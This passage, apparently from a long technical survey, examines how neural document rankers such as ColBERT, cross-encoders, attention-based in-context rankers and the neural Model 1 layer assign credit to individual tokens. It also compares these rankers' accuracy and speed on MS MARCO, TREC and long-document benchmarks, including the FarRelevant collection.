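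The vectors would not stay the same in practice, because later documents and the query draw on everything before them. This can help when one document is relevant only in combination with another. One question in Chen and colleagues' tests asks for the spouse of a leading speaker against slavery who published an antislavery newspaper. One candidate passage says that Frederick Douglass published the *North Star*, and another says that Helen Pitts Douglass was his second wife. His name gets a high score in both, although the question doesn't contain it. A ranker that processes one document at a time could not detect that the second passage is relevant.

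But the input order of the documents also affects the ranking. When Chen and colleagues re-ranked the same candidates from TREC-COVID, a collection of COVID-19 research articles, nDCG@10 was 66.8 with the best candidates first and 72.8 with them last.

They also argue that long documents gain no advantage because each query token's attention adds up to one, but that total covers the whole prompt. If attention is spread evenly, a document with twice as many tokens still receives twice as much. Subtracting the "N/A" score probably does more to correct this, since that score is also higher for longer documents.

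*Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models* (Gupta, You and colleagues, 2025) removes one of these dependencies. Its model, BlockRank, lets document tokens attend only to their own document and the instruction, while the query at the end can attend to everything. Other candidates can no longer affect a document's embeddings, but they still affect how much of the query's attention it receives. Gupta and colleagues also put a copy of the query in the instruction, before the documents, so the embedding of "pain" does depend on the query. They found that leaving out this copy lowered ranking quality.

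### Which heads to count

ICR counts every head equally, although many heads play no part in finding relevant text. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) kept the formula and the "N/A" correction but summed over only a few heads. They ran the model on queries with a known relevant document, measured how much attention each head gave that document, and selected the 16 heads that gave it the most (32 in a 70-billion-parameter model). Fewer than a hundred examples can be enough to select them.

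Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the language model itself depends on these heads. With the top 32 switched off, Llama-3.1-8B almost never found a sentence hidden in a long text. Switching off 32 heads that earlier researchers had selected for copying words from the prompt did much less damage. The two groups shared only eight heads. This is good evidence that the query-focused heads help the model find information, but the test doesn't show which words they use.

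A head can give the relevant document a lot of attention and an irrelevant one even more. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore scored each head *h* by how well it separates the relevant document *d*⁺ from the wrong ones *d*⁻:

$$S(h)=\frac{\exp(s^h(d^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s^h(d^+)/\tau)+\sum_{d^-}\exp(s^h(d^-)/\tau)}$$

Here *s^h*(*d*) is the attention that document *d* receives in head *h*, and τ is again a temperature. Suppose one head gives the relevant document 0.30 and a wrong one 0.35, and another head gives them 0.10 and 0.01. The first rule scores the first head higher, even though that head ranks the two documents in the wrong order. With τ = 0.1, the contrastive rule scores the heads 0.38 and 0.71, so the second head is higher.

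Tran and colleagues used the eight best heads, mostly in the middle layers. They could delete the second half of the layers with almost no loss of ranking quality. The shortened model can no longer write an answer, so only its attention weights are left to read.

In *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested both selections with Llama-3.1-8B and found that the query-focused heads did better on BEIR but the contrastive heads did better on BRIGHT. Their method, RouteHead, selects heads separately for each query. For each training query, they searched for a small set of heads that ranks its candidates well, starting from the 64 heads that rank best individually. They then trained a small network, the router, to predict such a set from the query's embedding.

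All three methods still give each document token an exact contribution to the score, because they only change which heads are summed. RouteHead uses the same heads for all candidates of a query, so the contributions explain the order within one list. They are not comparable between queries, and the score does not show why the router chose those heads.

### Training the attention

In *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ranker, QRRanker, so that 16 selected query-focused heads direct more attention to relevant documents than to the others. The raw attention totals vary from prompt to prompt, partly because of attention sinks, tokens that absorb a lot of attention whatever the query is. During training, they therefore rescaled the scores in each list to run from 0 to 8, which leaves their order unchanged.

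They also tried taking the largest attention weight instead of the sum, as ColBERT does with similarities, and report similar ranking quality. Two versions of the ranker could therefore perform about equally well but highlight different words.

In *HeadRank*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed a different weakness, which is that documents in the middle of the prompt receive almost identical scores when the list is long. They selected heads with a contrastive rule that also penalises attention spread thinly over many tokens. They then trained with only 211 queries, using pairs of documents one relevance grade apart and a loss term that pushes the scores in the middle apart.

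QRRanker and HeadRank still sum attention weights, which gives one value per document token, but training changes what the weights mean. In ICR they show where an ordinary language model attends when it reads the query, while in the two trained rankers they show where attention helped to separate good documents from bad ones.

### Correcting the amounts: ReAttn

Chen and colleagues found that most of the ICR score comes from a few tokens in a few documents, mainly in phrases that resemble the query. *ReAttn* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct both tendencies without training.

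Their first correction applies to document tokens that also occur in the query. It multiplies the amount for each by a weight based on rarity, as BM25 does, but counts only the candidates:

$$w(t)=\frac{\log\frac{N+1}{\text{df}(t)+1}}{\log(N+1)}$$

*N* is the number of candidates, and df(*t*) is the number that contain the token *t*. With 100 candidates, "shingles" gets a weight of 0.02 if 90 of them contain it, and "symptoms" gets 0.50 if 9 do. A word that every candidate contains gets a weight of zero, since it can't help separate them. At this point each document token still has its own amount.

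The second correction applies to whole documents. ReAttn measures how evenly a document's score is spread over its tokens with normalised entropy *E*, which is 0 if one token has the whole score and 1 if all tokens have equal shares. It multiplies the document's total score by 1 + *E* − *Ē*, where *Ē* is the weighted average of *E* over all candidates. If *Ē* is 0.6, a score that comes from one token is multiplied by 0.4, and one spread evenly is multiplied by 1.4. Finally, ReAttn divides all scores by their sum.

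We could still multiply each token's amount by the factor applied to its document, and the results would add up to the final score. But that factor depends on all the other tokens in the document and on the other candidates, so the results are proportional shares of the score, not amounts the formula computes for single tokens. A token can even lower the score by attracting attention, because this makes the attention less evenly spread.

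### Reasoning text in place of the query

A short query often leaves out names or facts that a relevant document contains. Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *RE3RANK*, let a language model fill the gap. It reads the question and the candidates and writes a reasoning trace of up to 1,024 tokens. A second model, which starts from the same weights, reads all of this again, and the score is the attention that the trace tokens give to each document:

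$$s(d)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\frac{1}{|u|}\sum_{i\in u}\sum_{j\in d}a^{h}_{i\to j}$$

Here *u* is the trace and *H* contains only two heads. Yan and colleagues trained both models together, so the first model learns to write traces that help the second model rank documents.

As before, each document token gets one amount. On the query side, the amounts now belong to words the user never typed. For "shingles symptoms", the trace might include a sentence about blisters, and a reader could check which document words receive attention from that sentence. This may explain more than two query words could, but training rewards traces only for improving the ranking, and Yan and colleagues warn that the traces are not guaranteed to be readable.

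### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each input token, and found that the two often disagreed. They also found that very different attention weights could produce equivalent predictions, so the original weights could not be the only explanation for a prediction.

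In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests, including comparisons with uniform weights and with models trained from different random starting points. They found alternative weights, but these performed poorly in a simple diagnostic test. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore argued that Jain and Wallace had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation.

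*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that both papers and a third from the same year, by Serrano and Smith, examined whether attention weights faithfully show how much each input token contributes to a prediction. It recommends methods designed for that purpose instead of attention weights.

The models Jain and Wallace studied use attention weights to average vectors, then compute a prediction from the average, so different weights can lead to the same prediction. ICR only adds up the weights and subtracts the baseline, so moving attention from a token in one document to a token in another changes both scores by a known amount. Jain and Wallace's objection therefore doesn't apply to the last step of these rankers.

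It does apply to the claim that the highlighted words are responsible for the score. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that the input to an attention layer is not necessarily the input to the model. In a middle layer, the vector at the position of "pain" in document A may also contain information about "rash" and "shingles", because they come before it. The vector at a full stop that ends a document could contain information about the whole text, so some of the attention to punctuation that Chen and colleagues treat as a bias may be useful.

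Gupta and colleagues examined Mistral-7B after fine-tuning it to name the relevant document. In one MS MARCO example, the colon and the last token of the prompt attended mainly to that document, more clearly than many of the query words did. The colon presumably does this because its vector contains information about the question and because the model is about to write the answer.

Yan and colleagues tested this more directly. They kept their trained scorer and its two heads fixed and replaced the text whose attention it uses. The table gives the percentage of relevant candidates that reached the top three, averaged over nine benchmarks, for the model with 4 billion parameters:

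| Text that supplies the attention | Trained scorer | Untrained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| The question in its usual place | 72.2 | 70.0 |
| The question, repeated to the length of the trace | 75.6 | 64.0 |
| A neutral sentence, repeated to the same length | 74.5 | 60.4 |
| The reasoning trace | 76.7 | 68.0 |
| The trace for a different question | 70.8 | not tested |

The neutral sentence, "Let me look through the retrieved chunks," contains nothing about the question. Yet with the trained scorer it ranked documents better than the question in its usual place did, and only 2.2 points worse than the full trace. Yan and colleagues explain that each position in the sentence draws on everything before it, including the question and the candidates, and that the scorer learned in training to use this information whatever words are there. The words still have some effect, since the trace for a different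 question did worse than the neutral sentence. But a display that credited "chunks" with finding "pain" in document A would be arithmetically exact even though the word "chunks" has nothing to do with why the document is relevant.

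## Which tokens come out as decisive, and what they stand for

In Yan and colleagues' test, the word "chunks" received credit for information that had reached its position from elsewhere in the prompt. The same can happen in ColBERT and other rankers that compare contextualised embeddings. The embeddings of the tokens that contribute most in these rankers can include information from the surrounding text, even though the tokens look much the same as those that matter in keyword search.

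### Rare words change the ranking most

In their white-box study, Formal and colleagues ran ColBERT on 400 queries from the TREC Deep Learning track, each with up to 1,000 candidates from BM25. They also trained a simplified version without mask tokens or markers, which removes most of the parts of the score that don't belong to any word. Its MRR@10 on MS MARCO was 0.343, compared with 0.349 for the full model.

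To test which words matter most to ColBERT, researchers removed each query word's terms from the MaxSim sum and compared the new document ranking with the original. They measured agreement with a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top of the list and equals 1 when the order is unchanged. Removing rarer words tended to change the order more. Agreement had a correlation of −0.4 with inverse document frequency (IDF), the logarithm with which BM25 rewards rare words. ColBERT's formula contains no rarity weights, so this preference must come from the embeddings.

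A correlation of −0.4 means rarity accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation. Some of that 16 per cent comes from tokenisation, because rare words tend to split into more pieces and each piece adds its own maximum.

Formal and colleagues also tested how much ColBERT relies on exact matches. For each query token, they took its average similarity in documents where the best match was the same token, and subtracted the average in documents where it was a different token. A large gap means that no other word is a good substitute. The gap grew with IDF (correlation 0.667), as in the query "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy":

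| causes | of | left | ventricular | hypertrophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 1.14 | 1.62 |

ColBERT relies heavily on finding the exact word "hypertrophy", while almost any other word can replace "of". These figures again add up the pieces of each word, and the gap of 1.62 for "hypertrophy" is almost certainly too large to be the difference between two cosines for a single piece. If the word had three pieces, the average gap per piece would be 0.54, less than the 0.64 for "left". BERT shows the same tendency before any training on ranking, and that training strengthens it for the rarest words.

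The query "the symptoms of shingles" fits the pattern less well. Agreement with the original ranking was 0.94 without "the", 0.87 without "symptoms", 0.93 without "of" and 0.88 without "shingles". Removing "shingles" changed the ranking only slightly more than removing "of" did.

One likely reason is that BM25 had chosen the candidates, so most of them probably contain "shingles" and the word does little to separate them. The other is that "of" mostly matched "shingles" in the documents, so the sum still includes information about the disease after the terms for "shingles" are removed. Dropping both words at once would show how much that information matters, but Formal and colleagues dropped one word at a time.

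### Which document tokens supply the score

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models*, examined the document side of ColBERT and COIL. They divided each document's tokens into ten equal groups, once by position and once by IDF. For relevant query–document pairs from MS MARCO, they then calculated the share of the best matches that fell in each group and the share of the score those matches supplied. If all tokens counted equally, each group would have 10 per cent of both.

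| Share in per cent | First tenth of the document | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| ColBERT, best matches | 34.4 | 2.6 |
| ColBERT, score | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| COIL, best matches | 34.2 | 2.8 |
| COIL, score | 45.4 | 1.6 |

In COIL, a match in the first tenth adds about 2.3 times as much to the score as a match in the last tenth, while in ColBERT the two add nearly the same amount. A plausible reason is that ColBERT scales every embedding to length one, while COIL can give a token more weight by making its embedding longer.

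Liu and colleagues suggest that early tokens dominate because writers put important words first. The embeddings may also favour early positions, since TK's embeddings came to depend on position when the model was trained on ordinary MS MARCO passages. A reader who sees most of the credit at the top of a passage can't tell from the scores alone how much is due to position.

Rarer tokens generally supplied more of the score in both ColBERT and COIL. When tokens were split into ten groups by rarity, each of the five rarest groups supplied more than 10 per cent of ColBERT's score, and each of the other five supplied less. In COIL, the share fell steadily from the rarest group to the most common. Stop words together supplied 25.7 per cent of ColBERT's score.

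Document tokens that also occur in the query supplied 69.1 per cent of ColBERT's score. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that ColBERT relies on words shared by both texts, as keyword search does. But the figure also includes matches between different words. When the query's "of" matches "shingles" in the document, that match's score counts towards the 69.1 per cent because "shingles" is also in the query. The share from exact matches is therefore probably lower.

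The shares also cover only relevant documents. A token that supplies much of a relevant document's score doesn't affect its order relative to an irrelevant document if it adds just as much to that document's score. Formal and colleagues' test of removing terms is more informative about the ranking, although it covers only query terms.

### What the embedding of "of" contains

An exact match on "hypertrophy" is easy to interpret if the word's embedding is nearly the same in every context. But a match involving "of" is weak evidence that the preposition itself matters if its embedding mostly reflects the neighbouring words. Formal and colleagues suspected that the embeddings of common words do reflect the surrounding text in this way.

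To check, they put all the embeddings of one token from the test documents into a matrix, one per row, and calculated its singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in perpendicular directions. They then divided the largest by the sum of all of them:

$$\rho=\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

The ratio ρ is 1 if all the embeddings point the same way, and 0.5 for two embeddings of equal length at right angles. It rose with IDF, with a correlation of 0.77, so the embeddings of rare tokens vary less with context. Word splitting can't explain this result, because the calculation treats each piece of a word separately.

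The number of occurrences might partly explain the effect. A token that occurs only once has a ratio of 1 whatever its context, and rare tokens have fewer rows in the matrix. Formal and colleagues found that the effect was much stronger after training on ranking, which the counts alone can't explain. But the trained embeddings have fewer coordinates (128 instead of 768), which can also raise the ratio.

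For the query "when did family feud come out ?", about a television show, the best match for the common word "come" was a word outside the query in 97 per cent of the candidates. These matches included "released" and "july", which suit a question about a date, but also "it" and "rodgers". A display that links "come" to "july" makes sense if the embedding at "come" stands for the whole question, but it is misleading as a statement about the word "come" itself.

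More recently, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unequal counts in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* by putting every word into the same 128 sentence templates. They tested ten language models, including BERT, with about 800 words from 16 categories, and measured how similar each word's 128 embeddings were to one another. Low similarity means that the word takes in a lot of context.

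A separate experiment measured how much information each of 800 words carries on its own. It inserted each word into 150 questions, such as one asking for the gender that goes with the word, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from the average answer for all 800 words. Rare words and words with specific meanings moved the answers most.

Cho and colleagues studied ten models and present detailed results for one, the text-generating model Llama 3.2-1B. In that model, the less information a word carried, the more its embedding changed with context, even when they compared only words with the same number of tokens. None of the ten models is a ranker, so the study supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in ColBERT. The mechanism could also explain why the weights that Abdallah and colleagues trained for SmallReason-ColBERT were higher for "to" and "What"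 than for "Hadley".

A word's embedding doesn't depend equally on all the words around it. When Cho and colleagues placed a noun before a pronoun, nouns for people and animals changed the embedding of "who" more than that of "which". If "of" gets credit for a ranker's score, we therefore can't correct this by dividing the credit evenly among the neighbouring words.

*ColBERTv2* (2021), which introduced a more compact version of ColBERT, tested the hypothesis that the embeddings for each sense of a word lie close together and vary only slightly with context. The analysis sorted nearly 600 million embeddings from MS MARCO, covering 27,000 different tokens, into 262,144 clusters. These clusters grouped related words, such as "photo", "image" and "picture", or terms to do with tornadoes, and contained fewer distinct tokens than clusters of random vectors did.

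This shows that most embeddings stay recognisably connected to their word. But there are almost ten times as many clusters as tokens, so a common word such as "of" could be spread over hundreds of clusters, each containing few other words. The result is compatible with Formal and colleagues' finding. In ColBERT, a word's label is probably a good guide to what its embedding represents if the word is rare, but a poor one if it is common.

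### When the encoder reads both texts together

ColBERT encodes the query separately from the document, so the embedding of "of" in the query can contain information about "shingles" but not about whether a particular document mentions shingles. The BERT version of the neural Model 1 layer encodes both texts as one sequence, so the embedding of a query token can also contain information about how well the document matched.

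Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, traced how this happens in a cross-encoder based on MiniLM, a compact model similar to BERT. They ran it on a document and on the same document with one more matching word added. Then they copied the output of one attention head from the second run into the first, froze everything else except the component under study, and measured the change in the score. Repeating this backwards from the score revealed a chain of three steps:

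1. In layers 0 to 8, 13 heads match tokens with identical or similar tokens, including query tokens with document tokens.
2. In layers 8 and 9, two heads copy the match information of the rarest query words to all the query tokens.
3. In layer 10, four heads pass this information from the query tokens to the classification token, which determines the score.

After the second step, the embedding at "of" in "the symptoms of shingles" would contain information about how well "shingles" matched this particular document. The chain appears to explain much of the model's behaviour, because a linear formula built from the match values and a measure of rarity reproduced the cross-encoder's scores with a median correlation of 0.84 on data from 12 collections. Lu and colleagues traced only attention heads, so other parts of the network may contribute to the rest.

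Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, looked for the same flow of information in three models, using four years of TREC Deep Learning data and six collections from other fields. MonoBERT is the standard cross-encoder built from BERT, in a base and a large version. In all three models, information about relevance gathered in the query tokens before it reached the classification token. The models differed in what happened next:

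| Model | Layers | Main sources for the classification token | Where the model refines the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 12 | query tokens | query and document tokens |
| MonoBERT-base | 12 | query and document tokens | partly there, partly in the classification token |
| MonoBERT-large | 24 | query and document tokens | classification token |

One test blocked all attention from the classification token to the other tokens, from the first layer up to a chosen one. Ranking quality held up until the block reached the last few layers, so the classification token must collect most of what it needs very late. Another test used the embeddings at each layer to predict a passage's relevance. In MiniLM, these predictions improved from layer to layer for query tokens, document tokens and the classification token. The evidence for MonoBERT-base is less consistent, because predictions from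 its classification token are already close to the final one by about the third layer.

These findings suggest a problem for a Model 1 layer on top of a cross-encoder, although neither study examined such a ranker. By the last layer, the query embeddings may already encode how relevant the whole document is, and the Model 1 layer may simply use that information. Its formula allows this because the network that computes the similarity T receives the transformed query embedding both on its own and multiplied by the document embedding. The network can therefore give every cell in a row a high value based on the query embedding alone.

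Suppose the "symptoms" row for the document "rash shingles pain the" contained 0.20, 0.19, 0.21 and 0.20, and every cell of that row for a document about roofs contained 0.04. The layer would rank the two documents correctly, and the row's total would still divide exactly among the tokens. But "the" would receive a quarter of the credit, because the cells would all reflect a decision made earlier instead of separate matches.

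An experiment could test this by encoding the query once with the medical document and once with the roofing document, then combining the query embeddings from the medical run with the document embeddings from the roofing run. If the roofing document's score rises close to the medical document's, the query embeddings contained the relevance judgment.

The result could differ from what the cross-encoder studies suggest, because training with a different final scoring step can change where information gathers. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) trained the same encoder to recognise passages by the same author, once with averaged embeddings and once with MaxSim. They then copied internal values between passages, one layer at a time, and found that the decisive information came together around layer 10 with averaging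 and layer 16 with MaxSim. Early in training, the MaxSim model relied on layers 5 to 10, probably for simple word matches, but later shifted to deeper layers.

That study used only 148 test cases and a task designed so that shared topics wouldn't reveal the author. Word matches are more useful in ordinary search. Formal and colleagues found that training strengthened these matches for rare words. Kulumba and colleagues' result is still a reason to test a Model 1 ranker directly instead of assuming it works like MiniLM or MonoBERT.

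### Dropping a term and deleting a word

For a query word *w*, the text-level effect of deleting it and its score-level contribution *c_w* are related as follows:

$$\text{effect of deleting }w=c_w(q)+\sum_{t\neq w}\big[c_t(q)-c_t(q\setminus w)\big]$$

Here *c_t*(*q*) is the contribution of token *t* with the full query, and *q*\\*w* is the query without *w*. Dropping the term measures only *c_w*. The sum covers everything *w* adds through the embeddings of other words.

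The next table uses invented numbers to show how much each query word adds to one document's lead over another in a late-interaction model without mask tokens.

| Query word | Full query | After deleting "shingles" | After deleting "of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| symptoms | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| of | 0.08 | 0.00 | – |
| shingles | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |
| **Lead** | **0.30** | **0.08** | **0.22** |

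Dropping the term for "shingles" lowers the lead by 0.10, but deleting the word lowers it by 0.22, because "of" and the other words also lose the credit they got from its presence. For "of", dropping the term and deleting the word both lower the lead by 0.08, so deleting "of" wouldn't show that its credit depends on "shingles". Deleting "shingles" does show this, and replacing "of" with another preposition would too. If "from" received about the same credit in the same place, the choice of preposition would hardly matter.

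With ordinary ColBERT, the comparison needs more care because deleting a query word makes room for another mask token, which adds its own maximum similarity to the score.

The effect of deleting a word from a document depends on the type of encoder. Edy and colleagues point out that in a causal encoder, later text doesn't change earlier embeddings. With MaxSim, deleting the last word of a document therefore has exactly the same effect as removing its column from the match matrix, but deleting the first word can change every other column.

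Most published experiments measure the effect of either dropping terms from the score or deleting words from the text. Formal and colleagues dropped terms. Qiao and colleagues deleted words from passages, but they used a cross-encoder, whose score has no terms to drop. Liu and colleagues came closest to comparing the two effects. They wanted to save storage by keeping only part of each document, and in a pilot experiment, discarding embeddings after encoding harmed ranking less than removing the tokens from the input.

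We would expect this if the remaining embeddings retain information about the discarded words. But Liu and colleagues give no figures for the pilot, and it compares ranking quality over whole collections, not the effects of individual words. Finding out how often a token's contribution is a good estimate of its effect would require both dropping and deleting the same words in the same model.

### Ways to limit the mixing

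Context-free embeddings prevent a token from getting credit for its neighbours. In KNRM and the context-free version of Model 1, "of" has the same vector in every query. Deleting a document word from KNRM's input therefore has the same effect as removing its column from the similarity matrix. The same is true of Model 1, except that deleting the word also changes the document length. But "shingles" also has only one vector, so the ranker can tell roofing shingles from the disease only by matching other words.

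The TK ranker is a compromise. For each token, Hofstätter and colleagues mix a context-free vector *t_i* with a vector that a few small Transformer layers compute from the whole text:

$$\hat t_i=\alpha\,t_i+(1-\alpha)\,\text{context}(t_{1:n})_i$$

Training sets α, which determines how much of the context-free vector remains. Because the mixture is a simple sum, the product of a query vector and a document vector splits into four parts:

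$$\hat q\cdot\hat d=\alpha^2\,q\cdot d+\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(q\cdot d_c+q_c\cdot d)+(1-\alpha)^2\,q_c\cdot d_c$$

Here *q* and *d* are the context-free vectors, and *q_c* and *d_c* are the vectors from the Transformer layers. The cosine divides all four parts by the same lengths, so it doesn't change their shares. Suppose α is 0.5 and "of" in the query matches "shingles" in the document, with *q*·*d* = 0.1, *q*·*d_c* = 0.2, *q_c*·*d* = 0.6 and *q_c*·*d_c* = 0.8. The total is 0.425, of which *q*·*d* contributes 0.025, or 6 per cent. A reader could see that this match has little to do with the word "of".

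This works only up to the match matrix, because the kernels that follow aren't linear. The vector from the Transformer layers also contains some information about the word itself, so the remaining 94 per cent doesn't all come from the word's neighbours. α is a single number for the whole model, although the evidence suggests that common words take in more context than rare ones.

Hofstätter and colleagues' ColBERTer uses whole-word vectors to keep a long word from gaining extra importance when it is split into pieces. But averaging the vectors for the pieces of "shingles" doesn't remove the information they contain from the rest of the sentence.

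Merging repeated words might remove some of the influence of context on their vectors. Each of ColBERTer's vectors combines an average of about 1.6 occurrences in an MS MARCO passage and 2.2 in a Robust04 news article. If the occurrences appear in different contexts, averaging weakens what is particular to each one and keeps what they share. This would help least in short queries, where most words occur only once.

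ColBERT, ColBERTer and TK encode the query and the document separately, which prevents the most serious form of mixing, where a token's embedding already reflects how well the document answers the query. Separate encoding does not prevent mixing between tokens of the same text, which is how "of" came to match "shingles".

In COIL, the query's "of" could strongly match an "of" in the document because both stand next to "shingles", although COIL would never pair "of" with "shingles" itself. The explanation would then show "of" matching "of", without indicating that the match depended on the disease.

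## What the readable layers cost in accuracy and speed

Context-free embeddings and separate encoding of the query and document make a token's contribution easier to interpret, but they also give the ranker less information, which can lower its accuracy. A readable ranker can also lose accuracy if its aggregator layer computes the score less well than a cross-encoder's classification token. Most comparisons between rankers mix these two losses. Boytsov and Kolter avoided this in their test of the neural Model 1 layer by running it on the same encoder as the opaque ranker they compared it with.

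### The same encoder with and without Model 1

Boytsov and Kolter built both rankers from the 12-layer BERT, trained them on the same MS MARCO queries, and used them to re-rank BM25's top 100 results. They trained every neural model with five random seeds and averaged the five results for each query. Boytsov and colleagues point out in their later study of long documents that a change of seed alone can shift results by a few per cent, so small differences from a single seed would mean little. The test used 2,693 queries for documents and 3,000 for passages.

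In the table, a ranker that reads one chunk processes only the beginning of a document, and one that reads three chunks processes up to 1,431 tokens. Passages always fit in one chunk. The times are for scoring 1,000 texts.

| Ranker | Documents: MRR | Documents: time | Passages: MRR | Passages: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.270 | 0.8 ms | 0.256 | 0.5 ms |
| BM25 + context-free Model 1, exported table | 0.307 | 16 ms | 0.298 | 2.4 ms |
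| BM25 + context-free Model 1, network | 0.311 | 3 s | 0.300 | 0.32 s |
| Plain BERT, one chunk | 0.387 | 39 s | 0.426 | 15 s |
| Plain BERT, three chunks | 0.376 | 82 s | – | – |
| BERT with Model 1, one chunk | 0.384 | 36 s | 0.426 | 16 s |
| BERT with Model 1, three chunks | 0.391 | 80 s | – | – |

The layer itself barely reduces accuracy or speed. On passages, BERT scores 0.426 with or without the Model 1 layer, and runs about as fast with it because BERT accounts for nearly all of the computation. On documents cut to one chunk, the Model 1 ranker scores 0.003 lower than plain BERT. On the smaller TREC query sets, its nDCG@10 ranges from 0.002 lower to 0.008 higher.

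The best Model 1 result on documents, an MRR of 0.391, also depends on reading more text. It is 1 per cent above plain BERT on one chunk, which isn't a statistically significant difference. It is significantly better than Model 1 on one chunk, by 1.8 per cent, but scoring takes more than twice as long. Plain BERT's MRR fell significantly, from 0.387 to 0.376, when it read three chunks and averaged their classification vectors.

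The contributions in this version of Model 1 are the hardest to interpret, because the query embeddings may already encode how relevant the whole document is. The layer may reduce performance so little partly because the encoder beneath it works much as it does in an opaque cross-encoder.

### Model 1 with context-free embeddings

The context-free version doesn't have this problem, but it is far less accurate. Boytsov and Kolter ran the network on a GPU, combined it with BM25, and improved on BM25 alone by 15 per cent for documents and 17 per cent for passages. With the exported table, the gains were 14 and 16 per cent. These gains are about a third of BERT's gain over BM25 on documents, and a quarter on passages.

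Part of the gain comes from splitting the text in two ways rather than from translation, because BM25 works on dictionary forms here and Model 1 on word pieces. Adding only a second BM25 score, computed on word pieces, raises MRR to 0.283 on documents and 0.270 on passages. The exported table improves on this baseline by 8 per cent on documents and 10 per cent on passages.

Training on ranking also raised the scores. A classic whole-word table learned by expectation-maximisation reached only 0.283 and 0.274 when combined with BM25.

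The exported table is roughly 2,400 times as fast as plain BERT on documents and 6,000 times as fast on passages, although it ran on a six-core processor and BERT on a graphics card. These figures compare how many texts each system processes in a given time, not how long a single user waits. Boytsov and Kolter suggest using the table to choose candidates for a slower ranker. Their own system did this, ending with BERT and Model 1, and took first place on the MS MARCO document leaderboard in November and December 2020.

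### More than twenty rankers on long documents

The gain from reading three chunks was small, and it was unclear whether the layer or the test collection was responsible. Boytsov and colleagues therefore compared over 20 rankers, training each with three seeds. Their baseline applied the same kind of model to only the first 512 tokens. The last column averages the relative gains over this baseline on MS MARCO, three years of the TREC Deep Learning track, and two types of query for the Robust04 news collection. All rankers in the table use BERT.

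| Ranker | Score splits by | MS MARCO: MRR | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated input | nothing | 0.394 | – |
| CEDR with DRMM | query token, but mixed with the classification vector | 0.385 | −0.9% |
| CEDR with KNRM | query token, plus a remainder | 0.379 | −0.2% |
| Neural Model 1 | query token | 0.398 | +1.8% |
| MaxP | passage (the best one counts) | 0.392 | +1.9% |
| PARADE Transformer | nothing | 0.419 | +4.2% |
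| PARADE Attention | passage | 0.416 | +5.0% |

MaxP scores every passage with BERT and keeps the highest score. The PARADE Transformer in the table combines the passages with two extra Transformer layers trained from scratch.

Model 1 did better than the two CEDR rankers, although they also use the classification vector. It scored 4 per cent lower than PARADE Attention on MS MARCO, but some of that gap may be due to how the rankers split documents, since PARADE's passages overlap and Model 1's chunks don't. A system that only has to show which part of a document was decisive could use PARADE Attention without losing accuracy in this comparison.

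The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of layer. Replacing BERT with ELECTRA, which is about the same size but pretrained differently, raised MRR on truncated MS MARCO documents from 0.394 to 0.417. No aggregator on top of BERT gained much more than that. All the long-document rankers took at least twice as long to run as their truncated baselines. The Model 1 results are for BERT only, so they don't show how well the layer would work with a better encoder.

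In the latest version of *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking*, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2025) also tested rankers that prompt commercial language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They still found that no long-document ranker beat truncated input by more than 5 per cent on average.

### Position bias and MS MARCO FarRelevant

Reading further into a document helps only if the answer is there. Boytsov and colleagues matched the relevant passages in MS MARCO to their positions in the full documents, which worked for about 85 per cent of the passages. Of the matched passages, 86 per cent began within the first 477 tokens. The average document has 1,400 tokens, so only about a third would begin there if passages were spread evenly. In a related dataset where crowd workers had marked the relevant text, the figure was 84 per cent. The 2025 version of the paper found the same early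 bias in four collections of long documents, and even in six BEIR collections that researchers usually treat as short texts.

Standard collections therefore can't show whether a ranker makes good use of a whole document. Boytsov and colleagues built MS MARCO FarRelevant to test this. Each document is a string of MS MARCO passages, exactly one of which is relevant, and that passage never starts within the first 512 tokens. They first tested rankers trained on ordinary MS MARCO documents, then trained them further on 50,000 queries from the new collection. The table gives the MRR on 1,000 test queries.

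| Ranker | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in random order | 0.052 | – |
| First-stage search | 0.207 | – |
| BERT, truncated input | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| Neural Model 1 | 0.085 | 0.396 |
| PARADE Transformer | 0.243 | 0.419 |
| MaxP | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| PARADE Attention | 0.300 | 0.337 |

Before further training, Model 1 ranked results much worse than the first-stage search had. After further training, it performed much better than MaxP and PARADE Attention, the models that had handled the change best.

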